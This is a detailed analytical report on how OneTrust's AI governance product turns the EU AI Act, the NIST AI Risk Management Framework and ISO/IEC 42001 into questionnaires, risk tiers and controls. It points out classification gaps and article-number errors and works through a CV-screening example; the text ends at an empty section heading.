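# How OneTrust AI Governance maps to the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

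## How OneTrust turns rules into questionnaires and controls

OneTrust is an American company that sells privacy, risk and compliance software. It was founded in 2016, according to Slashdot's software directory entry, *OneTrust Data & AI Governance Description*. Its OneTrust AI Governance product keeps an inventory of the AI systems an organisation builds or buys, sends questionnaires to the people responsible for them, and stores the answers, approvals and test results for later audit. In a press release, OneTrust (2026) presents the product as a way to translate laws and standards into controls that staff can apply day to day. A control is a specific measure, with an owner and a test, meant to meet a requirement or reduce a risk.

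The press release gives three examples of such rules, which differ considerably in force. The EU AI Act is a binding regulation that sets duties according to the risk of a use and the role of the company. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, while a deployer uses one under its own authority. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, is voluntary. It lists outcomes to aim for under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), and NIST issues no certificate for achieving them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, internal audits and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside body can audit an organisation against the standard and certify it. The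 certificate covers the management system and does not show that any particular AI system is legal.

OneTrust entered this market on 18 May 2023 with an early-access programme for selected customers. The launch text, published in Metro Atlanta CEO as *OneTrust Introduces AI Governance Solution to Inventory, Assess, and Monitor AI Risk* (2023), mentioned the NIST framework and the OECD's AI Principles but not the EU AI Act. CIO Influence's *OneTrust Delivers Visibility, Lifecycle Management, and Risk Mitigation for Enterprise AI*, a later announcement that the product was available on OneTrust's main platform, did mention the Act. Then, on 11 December 2023, OneTrust (2023) announced the general availability of a dedicated EU AI Act product. The company's spokesman called the law a "provisional agreement" at that stage, and the EU published the adopted text only in July 2024. The first version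 of the product was therefore based on a draft, and many of its article numbers later changed.

### From intake to audit package

The most detailed public description of the workflow is OneTrust's product page *AI Governance Workflows Built for Audit Readiness*. It gives the vendor's account of the design, and each customer configures its own version.

When a company wants to buy a tool for ranking job applications, the process starts with intake, the form in which a team registers a proposed use of AI. The personnel department enters the owner, the intended use, the data inputs, the type of output, the form of human oversight, any dependence on third parties, and the regulatory exposure. Each item goes into a named field instead of an attached document, so the software can act on it. If the form lists a third-party model, the product starts tracking the vendor. If it lists personal data,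 the product opens a data protection impact assessment, the risk review that EU privacy law requires for some kinds of processing. A customer-facing use gets a stricter assessment.

Public developer documentation broadly supports this. OneTrust's *AI Governance*, a reference for programmers who connect other software to the product, covers four kinds of record: models, datasets, AI systems and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software). A record has attributes, links to other records, a workflow stage, and fields for who created or changed it and when.

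OneTrust's claim that its intake involves "no reliance on individual teams to self-report" is too strong. Software can discover a model running on a cloud platform, but somebody still has to enter what the model is for and who oversees it, and correct routing depends on those answers and the customer's rules. For example, a rule triggered by customer-facing uses would miss the hiring tool because job applicants are not customers, even though the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

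Intake then triggers the assessments. An assessment template is a ready-made questionnaire whose answers classify an AI system or record its risks, and OneTrust's *Ship AI Faster With Risk Control Where AI Runs* advertises templates for the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Security reviews and a customer's own questionnaires can run alongside them. Help Net Security's *OneTrust platform enhancements accelerate AI adoption* describes an earlier release in which the intake assessment itself sorted projects by the Act's risk levels, and a system's overall risk included the risks of its underlying models and data.

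The answers lead to a risk tier, the company's own grade for the use, and the tier decides who must approve it. A slide deck, OneTrust's *Accelerating innovation with AI-ready governance* (2025), sets out what each tier involves:

| Risk tier | Review and guardrails |
|---|---|
| Low | "Fast-track": documentation, transparency, monitoring |
| Medium | As for low, plus formal acceptance of the risk and attestation |
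| High | As for medium, plus enhanced due diligence and review by an executive committee |
| Unacceptable | Rejection |

These names are easy to confuse with the Act's legal classes. A company might grade its hiring tool "medium" because few people use it and the vendor is well known, but its duties under the Act would stay the same. The same slide shows "Risk vs. ROI" beside the tiers. A company may weigh that trade-off in its own grading, but it does not affect the legal class.

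Low-tier uses get a short review. Higher-tier uses go through a chain of reviewers that can include legal, privacy, security, compliance and business leadership, and the product logs each decision with the reasons, the time and the person accountable. Once reviewers approve a use, the product assigns it controls from a central library. Each control has a named owner, a testing schedule, a current status and links to its evidence, the records showing that the control exists and works.

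On this description, the approvers decide before anyone has tested the controls for that system. A customer can close this gap by adding a later checkpoint. A 2026 OneTrust data sheet lists a gate that requires evaluations, approvals and policy checks before a model or agent moves towards release. A customer's auditor would need to check whether the customer has switched on such a gate.

When a control fails, a review lapses or a system drifts outside its approved limits, the product opens an exception, assigns it to an owner with a due date, and follows it through repair, escalation if necessary, and closure. OneTrust says the software also tracks patterns across exceptions, so a customer can see when the same control is failing in several places. The workflow ends with an audit package. The software logs every submission, answer, approval, test and closure with a time and a name, so it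 can assemble the history on request and sort it by framework, period or requirement. This is a real improvement for an organisation that keeps such records in spreadsheets and email. The package can show that a review took place on a certain day and who signed it, but not whether the reviewers reached the right answer.

### One control, several frameworks

The shared library of controls saves work. OneTrust's developer documentation for its risk products, *GRC & Security Assurance Cloud*, distinguishes a master control from its implementations. The master control is a general statement, such as that a trained person can overrule the system's output. An implementation is that control as it operates in one inventory entry, such as the hiring tool. The library holds controls from recognised frameworks and from frameworks customers write themselves.

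OneTrust can link each control to provisions in several frameworks. In its example, human oversight is a single control, and staff enter the test result once for use in every report that includes the control. An organisation under three frameworks can run one test where it might have run three. OneTrust's *Compliance Automation* describes a sister product for security teams, which offers more than 50 frameworks and has the slogan "Collect once, comply many". According to OneTrust, this product links each piece of evidence to the specific requirements it supports, instead of treating two controls as equivalent and copying the result across.

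The refinement matters because provisions that share a control seldom require the same thing. For example, the *Ontology overview* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, links two requirements to a single common control, "Encrypt data in transit". The first, from the payment-card standard, is to use strong cryptography when cardholder data crosses open, public networks. The second, SC-16 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, concerns the transmission of security and privacy attributes, which are labels specifying how a receiving system should treat the data. Encryption meets most of the first requirement. It can protect the labels required by the second, but it does not attach them. AWS says only that common controls "help address" the requirements.

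Reports that draw on a shared library reuse its mistakes along with its results. If a control is wrongly linked to a provision, or its test is too easy, the same reassuring status appears in every report that uses the control.

### Three operations under one word

Strictly, a mapping is a recorded link between a control or question and the requirement it is supposed to address. For example, a mapping can link a human oversight control to Article 14 of the Act. Vendors also use the word more loosely for at least two other operations. One is classification, which means deciding whether the hiring tool is a high-risk AI system and whether the company is its provider or its deployer. Another is collecting evidence that a control works, such as records of recruiters overruling the tool's ranking when it was wrong.

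Identifying the applicable provisions, matching controls to them and collecting evidence can each succeed while the others fail. A company may classify a hiring tool correctly but choose an oversight control too weak for the provision. It may match every control to the right article but work from the wrong list of articles, because it considered itself a deployer when its changes to the tool had made it a provider. Or it may keep excellent records showing that recruiters opened each file, when the provision concerns their ability to understand and override the output. More evidence does not fix a bad match, because it documents something the law does not require.

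*AI Risk Assessment* (2025), a template from OneTrust's competitor TrustArc, links its question about the AI system's intended purpose to three NIST subcategories (MAP 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4) and to Article 11 of the EU AI Act, which covers technical documentation. The link to Article 11 is sensible because the documentation must state the system's purpose. But Article 11 requires a whole technical file, and a single sentence would be enough to fill in the template's field.

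The FAQ on OneTrust's own workflow page matches two topics to the wrong provisions. It cites Article 61 of the EU AI Act for post-market monitoring, the duty to keep watch on a system after its release. In the adopted text, that duty is in Article 72, and Article 61 covers the consent of people who take part in real-world tests. Post-market monitoring was in Article 61 of the Commission's 2021 proposal, so the error seems to be left over from the draft. The FAQ also says that GOVERN 6 of the NIST framework covers risk tolerance, which comes under GOVERN 1. GOVERN 6 covers third-party software, data and supply chains. These errors are in marketing copy, and the templates that customers use may well be correct, but readers can't spot a wrong number without checking the official text.

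A slide from OneTrust's *0 to Scaled AI Governance Maturity Roadmap* shows the three operations together most clearly. When a new customer-service agent appears, the software reports an "EU AI Act violation" because sensitive personal data is unprotected. It then recommends redaction, confirms that a redaction guardrail is on, and produces a system card as the record. The slide doesn't explain why the unprotected data violates the Act, which contains no general duty to redact personal data; that is mainly a matter for EU privacy law. A guardrail that is on may also miss some of the data. OneTrust's own *Implement, evaluate, monitor* separates the search for gaps from the later work of measuring whether controls operate effectively and consistently.

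### From periodic forms to running systems

A questionnaire describes a system on the day someone fills it in, but models, data and uses change afterwards. During 2026 OneTrust has increasingly emphasized monitoring systems while they run. According to its product page, the product can monitor models and agents on cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, and block, redact or reroute their activity. Coverage depends on the platform, and OneTrust's descriptions of it are not quite consistent. In one list on the page, OneTrust says the product searches the interaction logs of both Bedrock and Foundry for personal data. In the FAQ, it lists log analysis only for Bedrock, and evaluation results and guardrail enforcement for Foundry.

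OneTrust's largest step so far is CORIE (Contextual Orchestration for Reasoning, Intelligence, and Evidence), which it announced on 29 September 2026. According to the company's press release, reprinted as IT Business Net's *OneTrust CORIE™ Governs AI Agents at Machine Speed* (2026), CORIE turns an organisation's policies and past decisions into rules and applies them at the tool call, when an agent asks another program to do something. It then allows the action, stops it or flags it for a person. In the company's example, a marketing agent requests data that it has no permission to use. CORIE refuses the request before the data reaches the model, and records the request and the policy behind the refusal. The checking system is separate from the agent.

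The Fall '26 release followed on 18 November. According to the press release *OneTrust’s Fall ’26 Release Brings Continuous Governance into Enterprise Workflows* (IT Business Net, 2026), the inventory gains a library of outside companies' foundation models, with warnings when a provider is about to retire one. It also gains an interactive chart of how systems, models, agents, risks and controls depend on one another, and dashboards for usage, associated risk, evaluation coverage and outgoing personal data.

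Both texts are company announcements, and neither gives an error rate or describes a trial with a named customer. If the features work as described, they improve the evidence only for controls that leave a record in software. A log can show that a filter blocked a request, but it provides little evidence of whether the hiring tool's overseers have adequate training or whether the company classified the tool correctly. CORIE also learns from a team's earlier decisions, so a team's misreading of a rule could end up being enforced automatically.

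### Outside assessments

The best-known outside judgement of OneTrust comes from the research firm Gartner, whose first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms places it among the "Visionaries". The chart dates from May 2026 and the report from 16 June. OneTrust's reproduction of the chart shows 13 vendors, five of them Visionaries, with IBM, ServiceNow and Truyo as Leaders. Gartner's *FAQ* names the two axes as Ability to Execute and Completeness of Vision; a Visionary does well on vision and less well on execution. ITSM.tools' *Most Software Buyers Misuse the Gartner Magic Quadrant* points out that the ranking reflects a company's sales, marketing, customer support and finances as well as its product.

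Gartner's companion report, *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), rates the same vendors on 13 product capabilities, including compliance risk management, evidence collection, audit trail and ease of implementation. Judging by their titles, none of the 13 covers the legal accuracy of templates or mappings, and Gartner describes its publications as opinion, not statements of fact. Holistic AI, a competitor, reports that it received the top score for AI risk and compliance, 3.90 out of 5, which would mean OneTrust scored no higher in that category. In *OneTrust Debuts as a Visionary in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*, Iyer (2026), a OneTrust executive, writes that Gartner singled out the product's inventory and end-to-end workflows. The post mentions no weaknesses, though Gartner's reports of this type normally list cautions as well as strengths. A summary by Spotlight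 AR suggests that Forrester, a rival of Gartner, left OneTrust out of its own AI governance ranking in the third quarter of 2025.

There is little evidence from users. In a testimonial that OneTrust chose and published, Blackbaud, a software company that serves charities, credits the product with faster approvals and alignment to the NIST framework. Slashdot has no user reviews of OneTrust's data and AI governance product. OneTrust's public documentation explains records and interfaces to programmers, but its questionnaires are mostly visible only to customers. Competitors are somewhat more open. TrustArc has published template questions with their mappings, and ServiceNow's *Assessment templates reference* describes each template's purpose. The reference also says that customers remain responsible for their own compliance. OneTrust has a similar disclaimer that its materials "do not guarantee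 compliance with applicable laws and regulations".

There is no known independent test of the accuracy of OneTrust's templates. Such a test would not be hard to design. Lawyers could agree on the correct class and duties for a few dozen AI systems, and several teams could put the same systems through the questionnaires. The results would show how often the product's answers match the lawyers' and how often two teams describing the same system get different results.

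## The EU AI Act: classifying systems and assigning duties

Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties for an AI system depend on the system's legal class and on whether the company is its provider or its deployer. In July 2026 the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, days before most of them would have started to apply. A questionnaire from 2025 can therefore classify a system correctly but give an outdated deadline.

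### The legal classes

The dates in this table come from the amending regulation, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Class | Typical case | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice (Article 5) | Social scoring | Ban | 2 February 2025; bans added by the Omnibus, 2 December 2026 |
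| High-risk through a regulated product (Article 6(1), Annex I) | Safety software in a lift | Full high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk through its use (Article 6(2), Annex III) | Ranking job applicants | Full high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes | Notices and marking | 2 August 2026; marking by generators already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
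| Everything else | Spam filter | No duties specific to the class | Not applicable |

A system can fall in more than one row. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk because of its use, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are dealing with a machine. Providers and deployers of systems in any class must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

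Under the product route, a system is high-risk only if it meets both of two conditions, according to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*. First, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that product must need an outside body's assessment under its own safety law. The Omnibus clarified what counts as a safety component. Software that only makes a lift more efficient or convenient does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. According to the law firm White & Case's client alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), this brings fewer systems into the high-risk class. The Omnibus also stopped most of the Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery law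 instead.

Annex III covers specified uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment relevant to a use listed in Annex III.

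A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their characteristics or behaviour, cannot use the exception. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that the exception is narrow in other respects too under the Commission's draft guidelines. For example, an AI agent made of several parts counts as a whole, so a company cannot exempt it part by part. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council refused, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

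### Who owes what

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment before release, and monitor the system afterwards. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, and tell the people it affects that it is being used.

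*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists three ways a deployer becomes the provider: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that buys a finished CV-screening tool is a deployer, but if it configures a general-purpose language model to rank applicants, it may become a provider and have to write a technical file and complete a conformity assessment. For a buyer, missing this change of role is probably the most expensive mistake possible on an intake form.

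The Omnibus made the change of role somewhat easier to manage. The original provider must now give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not make its system high-risk, so a useful intake form would ask for the supplier's terms as well as the customer's plans.

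### OneTrust's classification logic

The clearest public account of how OneTrust classifies systems is *Understanding the EU AI Act's Risk Levels* (McNally, 2023). McNally, product manager of OneTrust AI Governance, wrote it before the law was final, using the draft Act's risk levels. The software automatically rejects uses with unacceptable risk, automatically approves those with limited or minimal risk, and sends high-risk systems to manual review, where the compliance team decides whether the system is worth the additional duties.

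In McNally's example, a marketing team wants to write personalised emails with OpenAI's GPT-4. The project owner fills in an assessment describing the goals, the software rates the project "low-risk", and the project goes ahead without further review. "Low" is not one of the four risk levels in the same post, so it is unclear whether the system is limited-risk, which can carry Article 50 duties, or minimal-risk, which carries none.

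Some of the duties in Article 50 may apply to the sales emails. The provider of the system that generates the text must mark its output in a machine-readable way. The provider is normally the software supplier, but it could be the company itself if it built its own tool on GPT-4. Deployers must disclose AI-written text when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, which a sales email seldom does. If a chatbot answers customers' replies, the customers need to know that it is a chatbot. Approving the emails may well be right, but somebody has to settle these points first, and automatically approving everything below high risk skips that step.

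The class can also change while the technology stays the same. If the personnel department uses the email tool to send targeted job advertisements, that use falls under Annex III, which lists such advertisements under recruitment. A rule that classifies every GPT-4 email tool as low risk would miss the change.

Even for the banned uses, McNally was optimistic to write that the rules at both ends of the scale are clear enough for software to decide. The Omnibus has made that claim harder to defend by adding new bans, including one on AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For a provider, the ban can depend on whether such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and whether the system has reasonable safeguards against them. For a deployer, it depends on the purpose of the use. An intake form can easily record that a tool generates images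 of people, but that isn't enough to determine whether the ban applies to a provider or a deployer.

In the slides OneTrust presented in October 2025, even the fast-track tier requires documentation, transparency and monitoring, so duties now continue after approval. This closes much of the gap in the 2023 logic. However, the slides don't define "transparency", and Article 50 is fairly specific. Paul, Weiss note that, under the Commission's transparency guidelines, a notice buried in terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough, and no single marking technique is likely to meet all the criteria for AI-generated content. An organization that ticks a "transparency" box would still need to provide the actual notice.

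The slides' tiers are still the company's own grades and, whether high or low, don't indicate a system's legal class. An internal tool that reads trade secrets could deserve the highest tier and have no class-specific duties under the Act. The safest arrangement is to record the tier and the legal class in separate fields and never fill in one from the other.

### An illustration: a CV-screening tool

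In this invented example, a private retailer in the EU wants to buy a tool that scores each CV against a job description and shows recruiters a ranked list. The recruiters choose whom to interview.

The personnel department enters the purpose, the data and the vendor at intake. Filtering applications and evaluating candidates are Annex III uses, which points to the high-risk class. Even if the tool only prepares a human decision, which is one of the Article 6(3) conditions, the retailer cannot use that exception, because scoring people's suitability for a job from their personal data is profiling. A program that only booked interview slots might not be high-risk, since the draft guidelines leave room to exclude administrative recruitment tools that do not limit access to jobs.

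The retailer is the deployer as long as it does not change the tool's name, design or purpose. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the official text, lists the retailer's main duties. The controls and evidence are examples of what a company might choose.

| Intake answer | Duty under Article 26 | Possible control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters review the ranking | Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Named recruiters may overrule any score | Training records; sample of overruled scores |
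| The retailer supplies the CVs and job descriptions | Keep the input data it controls relevant and sufficiently representative | Review of job criteria before each campaign | Dated review notes |
| The vendor hosts the tool | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Retention setting and a contract term on access | Test export of old logs |
| The tool affects outside applicants | Tell them that a high-risk system is in use | Notice in the application form | Copy of each version |
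| Staff can apply for internal posts | Inform affected workers and their representatives beforehand | Consultation step before launch | Dated notice |
| The tool runs all year | Monitor it; if it presents a risk, suspend use and inform the vendor and the authority | Named person with power to switch it off | Incident file; record of a drill |

OneTrust's workflow can help with many of the duties in this table by assigning owners, sending reminders about overdue reviews and storing copies of notices. Human oversight is harder to verify. If the records show that recruiters followed the ranking in 98% of cases, the ranking may be very good, or the recruiters may have stopped reading the CVs. Someone would have to read a sample of rejected applications to find out.

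A template should also leave out duties that don't apply. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment mainly from public bodies and private firms that provide public services, so this retailer normally wouldn't need one. It would probably need a data protection impact assessment under privacy law, and under Article 26, deployers must use the vendor's information to carry out that assessment.

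The deadline appears to be 2 December 2027. Under Article 111, as the Omnibus amended it, the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley adds that this exemption applies by type and model, so it can cover later copies of the same product. If the vendor first sold this tool in 2026 and does not significantly change its design, the retailer could use it in 2028 without any of the duties in the table. To classify the tool, the retailer would need its date of first sale and a history of its design changes. OneTrust lists neither among the intake fields on its workflow page, so a customer might have to add them.

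### OneTrust's claims for Articles 9, 17 and 72

OneTrust also makes claims about three articles that bind providers. These concern the vendor of the CV tool more than the retailer.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the life of a high-risk system. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, adopts measures against them, tests the system, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OneTrust's *Operationalize EU AI Act Continuous Monitoring and Enforcement* says the product will keep risk records linked to live systems and adjust the "risk classification" automatically when models, data or usage change. This fits the requirement for a continuous process well, but it does not produce the measures, which for a CV tool could mean retraining the model or removing a feature that works against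 applicants with career breaks. Automatic adjustment is also safer for the company's own risk tier than for the legal class, because a spike in errors may raise the tier, but the class changes only if something legally relevant changes, such as the system's purpose.

For Article 17, on the quality management system, the same page lists governance in daily workflows and automatic audit trails. The official list is much wider. Serban and colleagues count 13 items, including procedures for design control, testing before and after development, data management, incident reporting and the security of supplies. OneTrust's product suits the items on accountability and record-keeping. Design control and testing happen mostly in engineering tools, so a governance platform would hold links to that work or summaries of it. The Omnibus lets providers scale these procedures to the size of their organisation,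 but they must keep the rigour needed for compliance.

Article 72, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*, requires providers to monitor a system after release by "actively and systematically" collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime. OneTrust describes software that detects events and incidents, classifies them and routes them to a response, but the article covers more than incidents. If the CV tool slowly began to score older applicants lower, there might be no single event to trigger an alert, and the provider would find out only by periodically comparing results across age groups. It would also need data from its customers, who see what happens to the applicants. The software could schedule this comparison, but the provider has to design it and include it in the monitoring plan.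 The Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027.

This OneTrust page gives the correct article number for post-market monitoring, but the company's workflow page still uses Article 61, from the 2021 draft. The mismatch suggests that OneTrust doesn't put all its public pages through the same up-to-date legal check. A prospective customer could see whether the templates share the error by checking the article number on the post-market monitoring control during a demonstration. The page with the correct number also says key high-risk rules apply "between 2025 and 2027", but the rules for regulated products now start in August 2028.

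### Conformity assessment

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. Serban and colleagues wrote a guide to these assessments, which OneTrust and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, published in April 2025. Its deadlines and treatment of machinery have since become outdated, but its account of the basic procedure is still useful.

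For most Annex III systems, including CV screening, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to decide whether the system meets each requirement, and then checks that the design process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. If all three checks succeed, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years.

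Biometric systems can need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess them, depending partly on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament briefing, only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. The Omnibus clarifies that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

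A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that result from a system's continued learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them in the original assessment and described them in the documentation. A provider without a clear record of the planned changes will struggle to show that a later change was among them.

Other parts of the assessment cannot come from a compliance platform. Someone has to test whether the CV tool is accurate and how it treats different groups of applicants. The tool has to generate logs, and its interface has to let a recruiter understand and overrule a score. The provider then takes legal responsibility by signing the declaration. A platform can store the test report and the signature, and block release until both exist.

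As a deployer, the retailer does not carry out a conformity assessment. If it completes a questionnaire called a "conformity assessment" about a tool it bought, the answers may help with procurement but have no legal effect. It would do better to obtain the vendor's declaration and instructions for use, and check that both cover the version it is buying.

### How far a questionnaire can settle the class

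Kuehne + Nagel, a logistics company, is the only named customer in a published example of OneTrust being used for this purpose. In a press release, OneTrust (2026) reports that the company's employees submit AI uses through a central intake, that the company classifies the risk of those uses in line with the Act, and that oversight continues through procurement, development and production. OneTrust's short account is good evidence that a large company organises its work this way. It doesn't show how accurate the classifications are, and it omits the number of systems, their breakdown by class, and how often lawyers changed the first result.

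AI systems were difficult to classify even under the draft Act. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies and could not determine whether about 40% of them were high-risk. The figure is out of date because the final text differs from the draft, but it suggests that the difficulty came from the rules as well as from carelessly completed forms.

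The Commission's guidelines on Article 6 should reduce the uncertainty, but they are late. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Arendt, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. Consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

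The draft also shows a weakness in intake forms. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* bases classification first on the intended purpose "as specified by the provider", but an intake form records the purpose the customer's staff have in mind. The two will probably agree for the CV tool, but a general assistant may come with marketing that promotes it for recruitment and a contract that forbids that use. Paul, Weiss report that such a blanket clause would not keep the provider's system out of the high-risk class if its other materials made the use feasible and foreseeable. To classify the assistant properly, someone would have to read the manual, the advertising and the contract together.

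Questionnaires are better at collecting facts than at deciding contested points. Staff can usually say whether a tool ranks people, whose name is on it and what data goes in. Whether a task is "narrow" or a risk "significant" is a legal judgement, and a form that accepts only yes or no hides any doubt about the answer. A customer can add an "unclear" option that sends the question to a lawyer, and record the lawyer's reasoning and the version of the guidelines used. When the final guidelines are published, the customer can find every system it classified under the draft and review the doubtful ones first.

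## The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001: matching controls to standards

The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both describe how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and they overlap enough for OneTrust to attach the same control to both. Unlike the EU AI Act, neither sorts AI systems into legal classes.

### The NIST framework

Of the framework's four functions, Govern covers the organisation's policies, roles and culture. Map covers what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers what to do about them, including whether to release the system. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), Govern applies at every stage, while a team can apply the other three to one system at a particular point in its life.

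The functions are divided into categories and then into 72 subcategories, each of which briefly describes a desired outcome. In MEASURE 2.11, for example, the outcome is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. For the retailer's CV-screening tool, this doesn't specify which groups to compare, which metric to use or how large a difference is acceptable. NIST offers suggestions in a separate Playbook, but it wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector and set no pass mark, so an auditor would have to set one before certifying an organisation. Two companies can therefore both claim "alignment with NIST" after doing very different amounts of work.

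NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. The notice on its website gives no publication date for the revised version, but it cites an instruction in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2 both mention demographic diversity, so their wording will probably change. MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models, might change too, although it doesn't mention climate change. If NIST deletes or renumbers a subcategory, existing mappings could point to the wrong text, as happened with OneTrust's reference to Article 61 of the EU AI Act. Customers would be wise to store the framework's version number with each mapping.

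### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out its requirements in clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation must meet all of them to be certified. It first decides which parts of its work the management system will cover (clause 4). Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (5). It then assesses the risks, chooses how to treat them, and assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals and society (6). It provides trained staff, resources and controlled documents (7), and carries out the plans (8). Finally, it monitors the results through internal audits and management reviews (9) and corrects what has gone wrong (10).

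Annex A adds 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control under a matching number, so B.10.3 covers control A.10.3. An organisation does not have to adopt every control, but under clause 6.1.3 it compares the controls it has chosen with Annex A and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. The retailer builds no models, so it could exclude some of the development controls. Anyone relying on a supplier's certificate should ask for this statement and the certificate's scope, because the certificate can cover one department while the CV tool comes from another.

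An accredited body carries out the ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, according to the OneTrust blog post *Managing AI compliance with ISO 42001* (Dalao, 2024).

### What OneTrust supplies

For ISO/IEC 42001, Dalao lists policies, controls, implementation guidance, evidence tasks, and assessment questions that help a customer define the scope. On its workflow page, OneTrust says ISO auditors check the records it keeps of control owners, tests and evidence.

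Those records cover much of what clause 9 requires, but not the internal audit or the management review. Someone impartial has to audit whether the management system works, and senior managers have to review the findings and make decisions. OneTrust can assemble the overdue tests, open exceptions and earlier findings for the review meeting. If the retailer's directors receive that material every year and never decide anything, the external auditor should object, because clause 9.3.3 covers the results of the review.

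OneTrust describes its support for the NIST framework mainly in terms of Govern, citing intake, ownership, standard reviews, and links between controls and evidence. In March 2026 OneTrust also announced a library of ready-made policies and named NIST's framework and the EU AI Act as examples of what it could turn into monitoring and evidence capture. OneTrust fits Measure less closely. MEASURE 2 alone has 13 subcategories, covering reliability, safety, security, privacy, bias and other topics. OneTrust's monitoring of running systems could contribute to MEASURE 2.4, which concerns behaviour in production, but most of the other results would come from engineers and testers.

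In the same press release, OneTrust gives Blackbaud as its customer example for NIST. Blackbaud connects the product to data platforms such as Databricks to speed up reviews and build in oversight at each phase. OneTrust doesn't name the subcategories Blackbaud worked on or give before-and-after review times.

### OneTrust's account of GOVERN 1, 2 and 6

OneTrust's workflow page describes three of the six Govern categories. The right-hand column of this table condenses NIST's subcategories.

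| Category | OneTrust's description | NIST's text |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1 | Policies and procedures | Legal requirements, risk tolerance, monitoring, an inventory of systems, and safe decommissioning |
| GOVERN 2 | Accountability and organisational roles | Roles and lines of communication, training, and executive responsibility |
| GOVERN 6 | Risk tolerance and governance processes for AI uses | Third-party risks, and plans for failures in third-party data or systems |

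The first two descriptions are short but fair. The third contains the FAQ's mistake about risk tolerance. NIST places risk tolerance in GOVERN 1.3 (deciding how much risk management a system needs) and MAP 1.5 (determining and documenting the tolerance).

The mistake would matter to the retailer because it buys its CV tool from a vendor. Under GOVERN 6.2, it needs a contingency process for failures in third-party systems it considers high-risk ("high-risk" here is not the Act's legal class). That could be a plan for recruiters to read applications by hand if the tool goes down during a hiring campaign. A team that followed OneTrust's description could file its risk-tier rules under GOVERN 6, mark the category as covered and never write the plan. The error also undersells the product, which tracks dependence on vendors and so could help with GOVERN 6 as NIST defines it.

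### How a crosswalk works

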